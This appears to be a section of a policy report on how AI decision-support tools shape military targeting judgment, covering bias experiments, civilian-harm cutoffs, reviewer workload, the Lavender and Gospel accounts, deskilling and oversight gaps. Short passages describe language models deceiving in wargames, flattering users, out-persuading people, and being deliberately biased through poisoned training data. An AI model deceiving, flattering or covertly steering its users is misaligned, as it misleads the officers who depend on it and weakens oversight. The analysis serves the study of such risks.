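The clearest controlled evidence on wording comes from medicine. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts for an online experiment. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

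One group worked without AI. The other four received advice from a language model that was either unbiased or designed to be much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others were told that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

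The table gives odds ratios for participants without AI and participants with the biased model. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police on 40 percent of white men, a ratio of 1.5 would mean they called the police on 50 percent of African-American men.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
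| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Clinicians: model suggested police or did not | – | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts: African-American or white man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-experts: model suggested police or did not | – | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Only the six ratios for recommendations are statistically distinguishable from 1. People who showed no measurable bias on their own took on the model's bias when they saw its recommendations, and clinical experience did little to prevent this. When they saw flags instead, they decided much as they had without AI.

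The wording clearly changed how far people followed the model, but whether it removed the unequal treatment is less certain. Among clinicians, the 95 percent confidence interval for African-American men was 1.06 to 2.25 with recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 with flags. These intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The summaries also stated race outright, which may have made participants more careful and so concealed biases they already had.

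Flags also weakened good advice. When the model was unbiased, a recommendation nearly tripled the odds that non-experts called the police (odds ratio 2.87), while a flag had no clear effect (1.18). The non-experts seem to have resisted the biased flags by ignoring flags in general. Clinicians did better, since they followed unbiased flags to some extent (1.57) and disregarded biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest the clinicians may have done so because the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, which they found unreasonable. If so, their responses only looked like calibrated reliance, and they might not have noticed a subtler bias.

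The recommendations and flags differed in frequency as well as wording. Participants who got recommendations saw one with every call, whereas those who got flags saw one only when the model detected a risk of violence. Part of the effect could come from seeing less advice.

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment directly with clinicians or soldiers. A flight-simulator study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, offers similar evidence. It compared three groups of nine pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One group had no aid, one had a display that reported the icing, and one had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the loss was greatest with the display that gave commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions.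 The groups were very small, but a cockpit in bad weather is closer to an air-defence post than an online survey is.

A display can be biased even if it only describes a situation and recommends nothing. *Owning Decisions*, an article on who can be held to own an AI-supported decision, argues that descriptive systems still carry biases towards particular goals and values. A tool that flags signs of hostile intent but never signs of children reflects a judgement about what the officer should notice, even if every flag is accurate.

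How the software is described also matters. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which some participants learned what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong and others what percentage were right. Overall, the paper concludes that warnings about error reduce how much people adopt an AI's bias. If that holds for soldiers, showing the error rate on screen would be an easy precaution.

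When people have minutes to decide, these results suggest that a labelling tool should display "possible launcher" rather than "nominate". But a crew with 20 seconds before a missile arrives may not have time to turn a description into a decision, so giving them an instruction may be worth the risk that it is wrong.

### When a number stands in for proportionality

The rule of proportionality in the law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers apply it by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided in good faith with the information available at the time. Jessica Dorsey, a lawyer at Utrecht University, thinks numerical estimates of civilian harm are displacing that judgment. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) begins with a practice that predates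 AI. Some armed forces, most notably the American one, have used a non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. The law contains no such number and requires commanders to weigh each case. Dorsey fears that, in practice, commanders check whether the estimate is below the cutoff instead of asking whether the harm would be excessive.

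She argues that AI strengthens this tendency because it produces estimates faster and for more strikes, and because presenting them as the output of a calculation discourages people from challenging them. The commander also sees the estimate early, and after seeing "4" may adjust it only slightly when new information calls for a very different figure, an error psychologists call anchoring. At the end, the file contains an estimate, a cutoff and a signature, but perhaps nobody has compared the deaths expected from this strike with its military advantage.

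Dorsey relies on legal reasoning and reporting, without an experiment on commanders. Her most striking evidence is an Israeli operator's statement to +972 Magazine. He said that forces in Gaza could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians, and that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". If he was right, the cutoff did replace judgment. But people chose the number 20, and the statement is shocking largely because that number is so high. A cutoff of zero would have required higher-level approval for every strike that endangered civilians.

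A partial reply to Dorsey is that recording a numerical estimate can constrain a commander's judgment. One officer may take "few civilians" to mean two, while another takes it to mean 20, and a commander who never writes down a figure can call any outcome proportionate afterwards. If the figure is recorded, investigators can compare it with the number of deaths that followed. If one brigade's estimates are repeatedly half the true number, someone can notice the pattern and correct the estimates. A headquarters can also see when two units accept very different levels of civilian harm for similar targets. Dorsey concedes that AI tools can help to protect civilians in some cases, though her paper concentrates on the risks.

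The form of an estimate has a good deal to do with whether it makes a commander's judgment more rigorous or replaces it. Suppose two strikes each have an estimate of four civilian deaths. One building houses four people who will almost certainly be at home. The other is empty on nine nights out of ten and shelters 40 people on the tenth. The expected number of deaths is the same (0.1 × 40 = 4), and a cutoff of five would allow both strikes. But in the second case an hour's surveillance could establish whether anyone is inside, and a commander who saw the range instead of the average would probably ask for it. Software can display a range as easily as an average, and its designers choose which one the commander sees. Dorsey therefore goes too far in writing that data processing leaves no room for uncertainty.

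An estimate's accuracy also depends on the records it uses. The school in Minab was apparently still recorded as part of a military base, so a calculation that relied on that record would have counted no pupils.

Part of Dorsey's argument would hold even if the estimate of deaths were perfect, because the estimate covers only the harm. The commander would still have to judge how many lives a bridge is worth. If the screen shows a figure for the harm and a blank for the military advantage, the commander may end up deciding on that figure alone.

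### Summaries that hide disagreement

Language models add to these effects by combining separate reports into a single account. Suppose one informant reports families living in a compound and another reports that it has been empty since Tuesday. A model summarizing both reports may write "the compound is believed to be largely unoccupied". Neither informant reported that, and because the summary hides their disagreement, the officer who reads it has no reason to ask which informant was closer to the building.

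*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, describes the same fault. Standard summaries by language models tend to create a consensus that the sources don't support. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a model that averages them gets 8,250, a figure found in neither source. When the study used a prompt telling the model to preserve conflict, the summaries kept more of the disagreement and attributed claims better. But the study used encyclopaedia history, which nobody had to act on within the hour, and a busy staff might still prefer the smoother version.

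Something similar can happen in intelligence on hackers, which is closer to military work. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that providers often blame different groups for the same activity. Tools that link names across reports can merge these conflicting attributions, making one group appear responsible for another's campaign. The paper traces the failure in forecasting to an assumption that past data are coherent, which is rarely true of intelligence about an enemy who is trying to mislead.

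A reader can correct for a bad summary by checking the original report, if the summary can still be traced to it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on such tools and distinguished drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. In verified intelligence, every claim can be traced to a source, stated confidence matches accuracy, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked the result. None of the reviewed papers demonstrated a system that fully met this standard. One system cited its sources with 96 percent accuracy. At that rate, a brief with 25 citations would have one wrong citation on average and, if errors are independent, about a 64 percent chance of at least one. Even correct citations don't show which reports the model left out.

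Models also tend to agree with the person asking, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people like to hear that they are right. An intelligence officer who asks whether the night's radio traffic confirms an attack may get a fluent, detailed yes. If she had asked whether it confirmed an exercise, the model might have said yes to that instead, citing the same intercepts. The answer would then repeat her own expectation while looking like independent analysis.

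### How models lean in a crisis

A model that drafts courses of action may also favour some kinds of action. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios. International relations specialists wrote the scenarios so that different real states could take the decision-maker's role. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 responses.

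In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers, most of them threats, ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Google's Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed by more than chance, but none did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons. A headquarters that switched to another supplier's model could therefore receive more forceful advice even though no one had chosen a more forceful policy, and testing the models on a different subject might not reveal the difference beforehand.

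These tendencies appear in averages over many answers. The models often answered the same question differently when asked again, and all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once can't tell whether the answer reflects a consistent tendency or chance.

The user's description of the crisis affected some models as well. When the researchers added sentences saying that the nation's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often. An alarmed officer might receive more alarming advice from such a model and take it as confirmation. The benchmark can't show whether models defer to stated opinions more generally, because its arms-control and proliferation scenarios always included a local official's opinion, and Jensen and colleagues had no version without one for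 comparison.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when North Korea was the acting state. That may be a fair reading of North Korean strategy, but the researchers say their design can't show whether it is. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) also found that models' recommendations varied with the country and the scenario, particularly where military escalation was possible. Allies using the same model on the same facts could therefore receive different advice.

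In these tests a model picked from a fixed list, with no correct answer, no intelligence files and no colleagues. A real staff would more often ask a model to write the list of options, mostly for conventional operations. The percentages shouldn't be applied to that work, but models probably differ there too, in ways a tester can measure.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models play out whole crises against one another as leaders of nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Deadlines changed their behaviour sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games but only a third of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and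 75 percent of those with a time limit.

A staff that uses a model with this habit might get a set of options that contains no concession. Payne didn't test that, because his models played leaders rather than advisers. A model that never picks withdrawal might still list it when someone asks for five options. Every game also produced a winner and a loser, which may have made concession less attractive than it is in diplomacy. The effect of deadlines seems more worrying in practice, since a unit could test a model in calm conditions and then rely on it in a crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier wargames also found sudden escalation with no predictable pattern.

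### Persuasion by volume

A staff officer can reject a model's draft, but its arguments may persuade her not to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 to 6 percentage points further, depending on the estimate, than elite debaters, who included four world champions. After about eight hours of coaching with the same AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

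The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed. With those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

Military staff should be harder to persuade than these participants because they know their subject, can consult colleagues, and usually know when they are reading a machine's work. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell their participants when they were reading a machine's work. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, while a tool for summarising intelligence has no such instruction.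 The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this does little to help if an officer approves a strike within the hour.

The influence of volume is the part most likely to carry over. A brief with 40 specific claims may convince an officer who has time to check only three. In the Israeli experiments on strike approvals, more detail closed the gap between AI and human sources, and volume may have been part of the reason.

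### Accident, enemy action or the model itself

Most of this steering can happen without ill will. An engineer picks a threshold that looks good in testing, a designer copies a form with its defaults, and a model learns a bias from its training data. The evidence for accidental steering is fairly good, at least outside the armed forces. Nobody is known to have deliberately introduced the differences measured in the nuclear benchmark, and Adam and colleagues cite biased recommendations in ordinary medical and criminal-justice software.

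Their experiment also shows that deliberate steering can take little effort. They biased GPT-2, an early language model, by training it further on 2,000 short sentences, and the bias affected clinicians' decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone has used corrupted data to steer an army's decisions. That would be harder, because an enemy would first have to reach a military system's training data or its supplier. Planting false reports in the sources that a system reads would be easier, and a tool designed on the assumption that its sources agree could blend them with the genuine ones. A careful enemy would also avoid a general bias, which routine testing might reveal. He might want a model to be accurate about every vehicle except launchers with one pattern of camouflage.

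The evidence that a model might steer its users on purpose is weaker. Payne's models announced intentions they didn't follow, without being prompted to deceive. But they were playing against an opponent in a game that separated public signals from private actions, where bluffing is normal. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with its own objectives could persuade its auditors, but the models they tested were following instructions. The two studies make it plausible that a model could mislead military staff, but neither tested whether one would.

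A colonel's screen looks the same whether a clerk, an enemy or the model removed an option. To find the cause, an investigator needs the training data, the settings and the model version in use at the time.

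## Speed, volume and lost practice

Even with sound advice, a full set of options and neutral wording, a reviewer may not have time to judge the case. If N reviewers each work H hours a day and together handle R recommendations a day, they have on average at most 3,600 × N × H ÷ R seconds for each one. Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have 432 seconds per recommendation if they handled 1,000 a day, and 86 seconds if they handled 5,000.

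Both volumes are capacity figures for Maven, and US forces have struck far fewer targets than that. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The ten reviewers are invented, but any headquarters can put in its own numbers. The example headquarters would need 50 reviewers to keep 432 seconds per case at the higher volume.

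People also eat, hand over to the next shift and answer the phone, so the real figures are lower.

| Average time per case, ten reviewers | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 hours go to reviewing | 432 seconds | 86 seconds |
| A third of the shift goes to other things | 288 seconds | 58 seconds |
| The same, with two people checking each case | 144 seconds | 29 seconds |

A reviewer with seven minutes can enlarge an image, compare it with last week's and perhaps call the crew that filmed it, but in 29 seconds she can read the label and look at one picture. She will first drop the checks that require an answer from someone else, such as asking whether a building has changed hands, and these are often the only checks that could reveal something missing from the file. If she never examines the evidence, her decision can't depend on her own reading of it, even when the recommendation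 is right.

A headquarters can leave more time for difficult cases by spending less on easy ones. If 90 percent of cases need only 30 seconds each, the ten reviewers have over an hour for each remaining case at 1,000 cases a day, and about ten minutes at 5,000. But the difficult cases have to be identified before anyone has reviewed them. If the software sorts cases by its own confidence, the mistakes it is confident about will get only 30 seconds of review.

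### What the claims about tempo rest on

The claim that 20 people with Maven matched a staff of more than 2,000 comes from Probasco, who based it on exercises and on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes a later interview in which Maven's chief architect at Palantir repeated the numbers. He said he "saw stats" to this effect, which doesn't add independent evidence. Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

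Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. For the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Sankar was promoting his company's product and gave no supporting data. If he was right, and that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes.

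The pace of the strikes is better documented. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The 38-day total averages about 340 a day, which fits the CSIS estimate, reported in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Ten reviewers could give each of 340 targets about 21 minutes. If they had to reject nine nominations for every one they approved, they would have about two minutes per nomination. Nobody can tell how hurried the reviews were from the number of strikes without also knowing how many nominations staff rejected.

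The pace does not prove that AI was responsible. In an interview published as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the first day's total of a thousand targets "doesn't have to be because of AI". Staff may have examined many of those targets in peacetime, when they had weeks for each. However, CENTCOM credits AI with cutting some processes from days or hours to seconds.

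Some of that speed involves no loss of judgment. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time it takes for intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery sooner has more time to decide what to do about it. Speed weakens judgment when a headquarters uses all the time it saves to handle more targets.

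### Lavender and Gospel in use

The most detailed account of hurried approval is Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), about the Israeli system of that name, which reportedly rates individuals. Abraham reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Early in the war, he wrote, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence, although the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

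These claims come from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by initials. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify them. The often-repeated figure of 20 seconds per target has less support than the other claims because it is one officer's description of their own routine, as the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) shows. The error rate comes from the officers' account of an internal check, in which staff examined a random sample of several hundred names and confirmed a link to Hamas for 90 percent. If the 10 percent error rate held for the entire list, about 3,700 people on it had no such link. The actual rate may have been different, because an error rate measured at one cutoff score is a poor guide to the error rate among people added by a lower cutoff.

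At 20 seconds each, the ten reviewers in the earlier example could clear all 37,000 names in less than two days. But more time alone would have helped little. The officers said they mostly confirmed that the target was a man, since Lavender was supposed to mark only men. Reviewers can catch a woman marked by mistake this way, but they can't identify a civil defence worker whose habits resemble a fighter's, however long they spend confirming that he is male.

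The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. The statement about directives and the officers' account could both be true, because a written rule doesn't establish what people did in October 2023. The statement about the database is hard to reconcile with reports of a system that scores people. In an earlier statement recorded in the AI Incident Database, the IDF acknowledged "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", though that may refer to Gospel. Both the allegations and the denial rest on the word of those involved, and the logs that could settle the matter are not public.

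Israel's use of Gospel, its system for marking buildings, is less disputed. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and the military said it was using Gospel to select many of them in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military also said that Gospel reduced civilian casualties. It didn't say how many of the targets Gospel had proposed, so the total doesn't show how much the system contributed.

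A later interpretation is that commanders' own thresholds explain the pattern better than deference to a machine does. These thresholds were the score at which a person became a target and the number of bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. More than a dozen people spoke to reporters for an NZ Herald article, and those familiar with the military's practices said it had significantly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Some of them argued that automation had enabled the change by making it easy to produce many targets, including low-level militants. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* likewise argues that AI amplified existing failures but did not cause the death toll.

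Abraham's own reporting is compatible with this. He told Democracy Now! that the deaths resulted from the targeting systems combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. The two causes multiply each other. If software makes a target list ten times longer and commanders accept ten times as many deaths per strike, the toll can rise a hundredfold, and it makes little sense to assign each a share of the rise. Anyone checking such a system therefore needs a record of who set the thresholds, and when, as well as a record of the reviewers' behaviour.

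### Restraint when targets are plentiful

Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, and Yahli Shereshevsky are concerned about what would happen even if the software made no mistakes. As Shereshevsky summarizes their argument, the law of armed conflict forbids some attacks and permits others but doesn't require a force to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find targets fast enough. Software removes this last constraint, so armed forces come closer to attacking every target the law allows. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

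The law does little to stop this because its proportionality test applies to each attack separately. If each strike kills two bystanders, 100 strikes kill 200 people and 18,000 strikes kill 36,000. Each strike could still be lawful, and there may be no officer who decided to accept 36,000 deaths in total.

Proportionality should get harder to satisfy as the target list grows, because the first 100 targets are presumably the most valuable. Destroying a missile factory might justify two civilian deaths, but killing a lone sentry would not. This limits strikes only if someone weighs each one individually. A unit that just checks the estimated civilian deaths against a fixed cutoff would approve the strike on the sentry as readily as the one on the factory.

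Shany and Shereshevsky suggest, among other responses, a presumption that AI-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or a rule that permits such strikes only against high-value targets. The rule would require someone to define "high-value", and the defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. The presumption would use a number much like the cutoffs Jessica Dorsey criticises, but as a presumed legal limit rather than a trigger for higher-level approval.

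Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether a bitter urban war would have been much less destructive without such systems, or whether the same armies would have struck as widely as human capacity allowed. History gives some reason for doubt, because air forces ran through their target lists before they had software of this kind. In July 2026, CENTCOM's commander reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, compares this to remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan.

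*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines whether Maven affected civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced its algorithms in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased afterward and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. Comparing the years before and after therefore can't separate the software's effect from that of the rule change.

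### Pressure to approve

The way an organisation measures performance can also discourage reviewers from questioning targets. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by how efficient targeting became, not by whether they met software milestones. That probably gave soldiers a more useful product. Applying the same measure to reviewers is riskier, because a cell looks more efficient when it questions fewer targets.

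Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that American leaders in the Iran war had focused on how many targets they struck and had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This is a judgment on strategy and doesn't show that any American reviewer had a quota. The Israeli evidence is more direct, though it is also testimony. One officer told Abraham that superiors constantly shouted for more targets, and that the unit lowered its threshold for attack on days when too few people had high scores. If so, the demand for more targets determined who the unit treated as a militant.

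Even without a quota, refusing usually makes more trouble for a reviewer than approving. As an invented example, suppose a recommendation has a one in five chance of being wrong, and the force's investigators discover one in ten wrong strikes. If the reviewer approves it, the chance that anyone ever confronts her with a mistake is one in 50. If she refuses, she has to write a reason that night, and a superior who wanted the strike may ask her about it in the morning. A careful reviewer could therefore come to approve cases she doubts without trusting the machine at all, and a survey of her attitude to AI would not reveal the problem.

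The calculation changes if investigators discover most wrong strikes. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can make that kind of error faster. He was speaking mainly about learning from mistakes, but expecting an investigation also gives a reviewer a reason to refuse a strike.

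Responsibility is also spread over many people. An analyst, a weaponeer, a lawyer and a commander may all handle a strike request, after engineers have trained the model and set its thresholds. If the strike is wrong, each of them can truthfully say that someone else supplied the part that was wrong. Shared responsibility can also weaken checking. Suppose five people each have a 30 percent chance of catching an error. If they check independently, at least one of them will catch it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If the last four assume that the first has checked, the chance stays at 30 percent, even though all five have signed off. The IDF's rule that analysts must verify targets independently is meant to prevent this, but it works only if analysts have other evidence to consult. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that cognitive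 bias, system error and speed can together distort both oversight and accountability.

### Skills that fade without use

An analyst who used to search raw footage for launchers, and now confirms the boxes that software draws around possible ones, gets less practice at searching. Any loss of skill may go unnoticed while the software works, but it matters when the enemy changes its camouflage or jams the network and the analyst has to search again.

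The best-known measurement of such a loss concerns doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the video of a patient's bowel. It compares examinations from the three months before the software arrived with later ones that doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners who had never learned the skill.

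The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted the software. The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in total, so tired or hurried doctors could account for part of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may have kept it but fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, even when it was off. A warning might be enough to break that habit, but doctors who had lost the skill would need practice to rebuild it.

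No armed force appears to have published a comparable measurement of its targeting staff before and after they adopted AI. Analysts also search images for rare objects, so the evidence from doctors makes a similar loss of skill plausible, but it can't be used to predict how large the loss would be or how quickly it would appear. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and who worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because they knew what the algorithm should have found. A recruit who has only confirmed boxes drawn by an algorithm may never acquire that knowledge. Comparing experienced staff before and after adoption would not detect this, because the recruit has never done the work without AI.

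Moral practice, the habit of deciding case by case whether a killing is justified and feeling answerable for it, may fade in a similar way. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the erosion of moral agency among the risks of decision-support systems, and *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal. A commander who has mostly checked estimates against a cutoff has less practice at judging strikes, and fewer past judgments to compare a new case with, than one who has weighed each strike himself for years. He may also find strikes easier to approve.

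*Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes an Israeli soldier who described the distance as an advantage. "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism," he said, adding that "the machine did it coldly." He has a point, because people in the Israeli experiments who felt vengeful reportedly approved more strikes. A machine's list might restrain a grieving officer, or it might remove the discomfort that would have made him look again. The experiments tested each participant over a short period, so they can't show whether an officer who has approved several hundred nominations considers the next one as carefully as the first.

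## Setting up a check and deciding what to record

A strike file looks the same whether the analyst studied the image or clicked past it, and a list of options looks complete even if one is missing. People rarely notice these effects unless they check for them. Whoever checks needs the authority to do so, access to the software and its users, and records made at the time of the decision.

### Who has a duty to look

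The main US policy on human judgment in the use of force is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as well as rigorous verification of hardware and software, realistic testing, and training and tactics for each system. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't explain "appropriate levels", so a tester has to define the phrase before checking anything.

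The directive covers only weapon systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive therefore doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because people assume it preserves human judgment as long as it doesn't itself use force.

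This boundary can separate two uses of the same algorithm. A ranking algorithm inside a missile battery is part of a weapon system, so the directive applies. If the same algorithm ranks trucks for a targeting cell in a headquarters, the directive probably doesn't apply, although people may act on either ranking within a minute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update could bring targeting software under the directive or confirm its exclusion.

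Decision-support systems are still subject to some rules. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out responsibilities and procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which seems broad enough to include them. The law of armed conflict applies to a strike whatever software helped to plan it. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which include Britain but not the United States, must also review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, though a state might not classify a decision-support system as any of these. The directive's exclusion matters mainly because a programme office can show that its targeting software works without having to show that the person using it still exercises judgment.

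Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. They want the Pentagon to name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and to have operators carefully review every such target at each stage. They also want it to keep logs and readable traces of the model's reasoning, and to make legal reviews mandatory. The logs would help any later check, although a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Reviewing every target carefully would be hard at high volume. The ten reviewers in the earlier example had 86 seconds per case at 5,000 cases a day, and three rounds of review would leave 29 seconds per round. Naming an accountable person establishes who takes the blame, but that person may have had little influence on the decision.

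International commitments are looser. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It isn't legally binding, but it calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to judge it in context and mitigate automation bias. A state could meet this commitment by running a course without checking whether it changed anyone's behaviour. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that 130 governments support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. But an instrument limited to such weapons could leave out decision support, as the US directive does.

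In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the US Congress directed a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the panel approved further rules that July, though its approval doesn't make them law. A framework for assessing models may not examine how using them affects people's judgment.

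### Who can get at the evidence

The Pentagon also has six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, which encourage monitoring systems in real time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how programmes apply them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and improve tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that helps with education on the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

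Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage, when an official may reasonably not know who will monitor the system. But a team that puts off deciding this may deploy software that keeps no usable log, and nobody can recover those records later.

The GAO's findings also depend on what officials chose to report. Other bodies can see different parts of the evidence:

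- Programme testers can watch users work with the system under controlled conditions and change what appears on the screen. They do most of this before fielding, with users who know they are in a test, and they may never see the logs from operations.
- Inspectors general, who audit and investigate from inside the department, can demand classified files and interview staff. They can't demand records that nobody kept.
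- Vendors often hold the model versions, default settings and history of changes. They also have a product to sell, and they may not learn whether a supposed launcher turned out to be a crane.
- Legislators can summon witnesses and change the law, but they seldom see individual strike files.

The commander of the unit can see more of the daily work than any of these bodies, but is the least independent of it. A useful check will probably combine several of them. For example, an inspector general could draw the sample of cases and programme testers could analyse it. The vendor may hold part of the evidence, so the force should secure its right to the logs and version history in the purchase contract, which is much easier than negotiating access after an accident.

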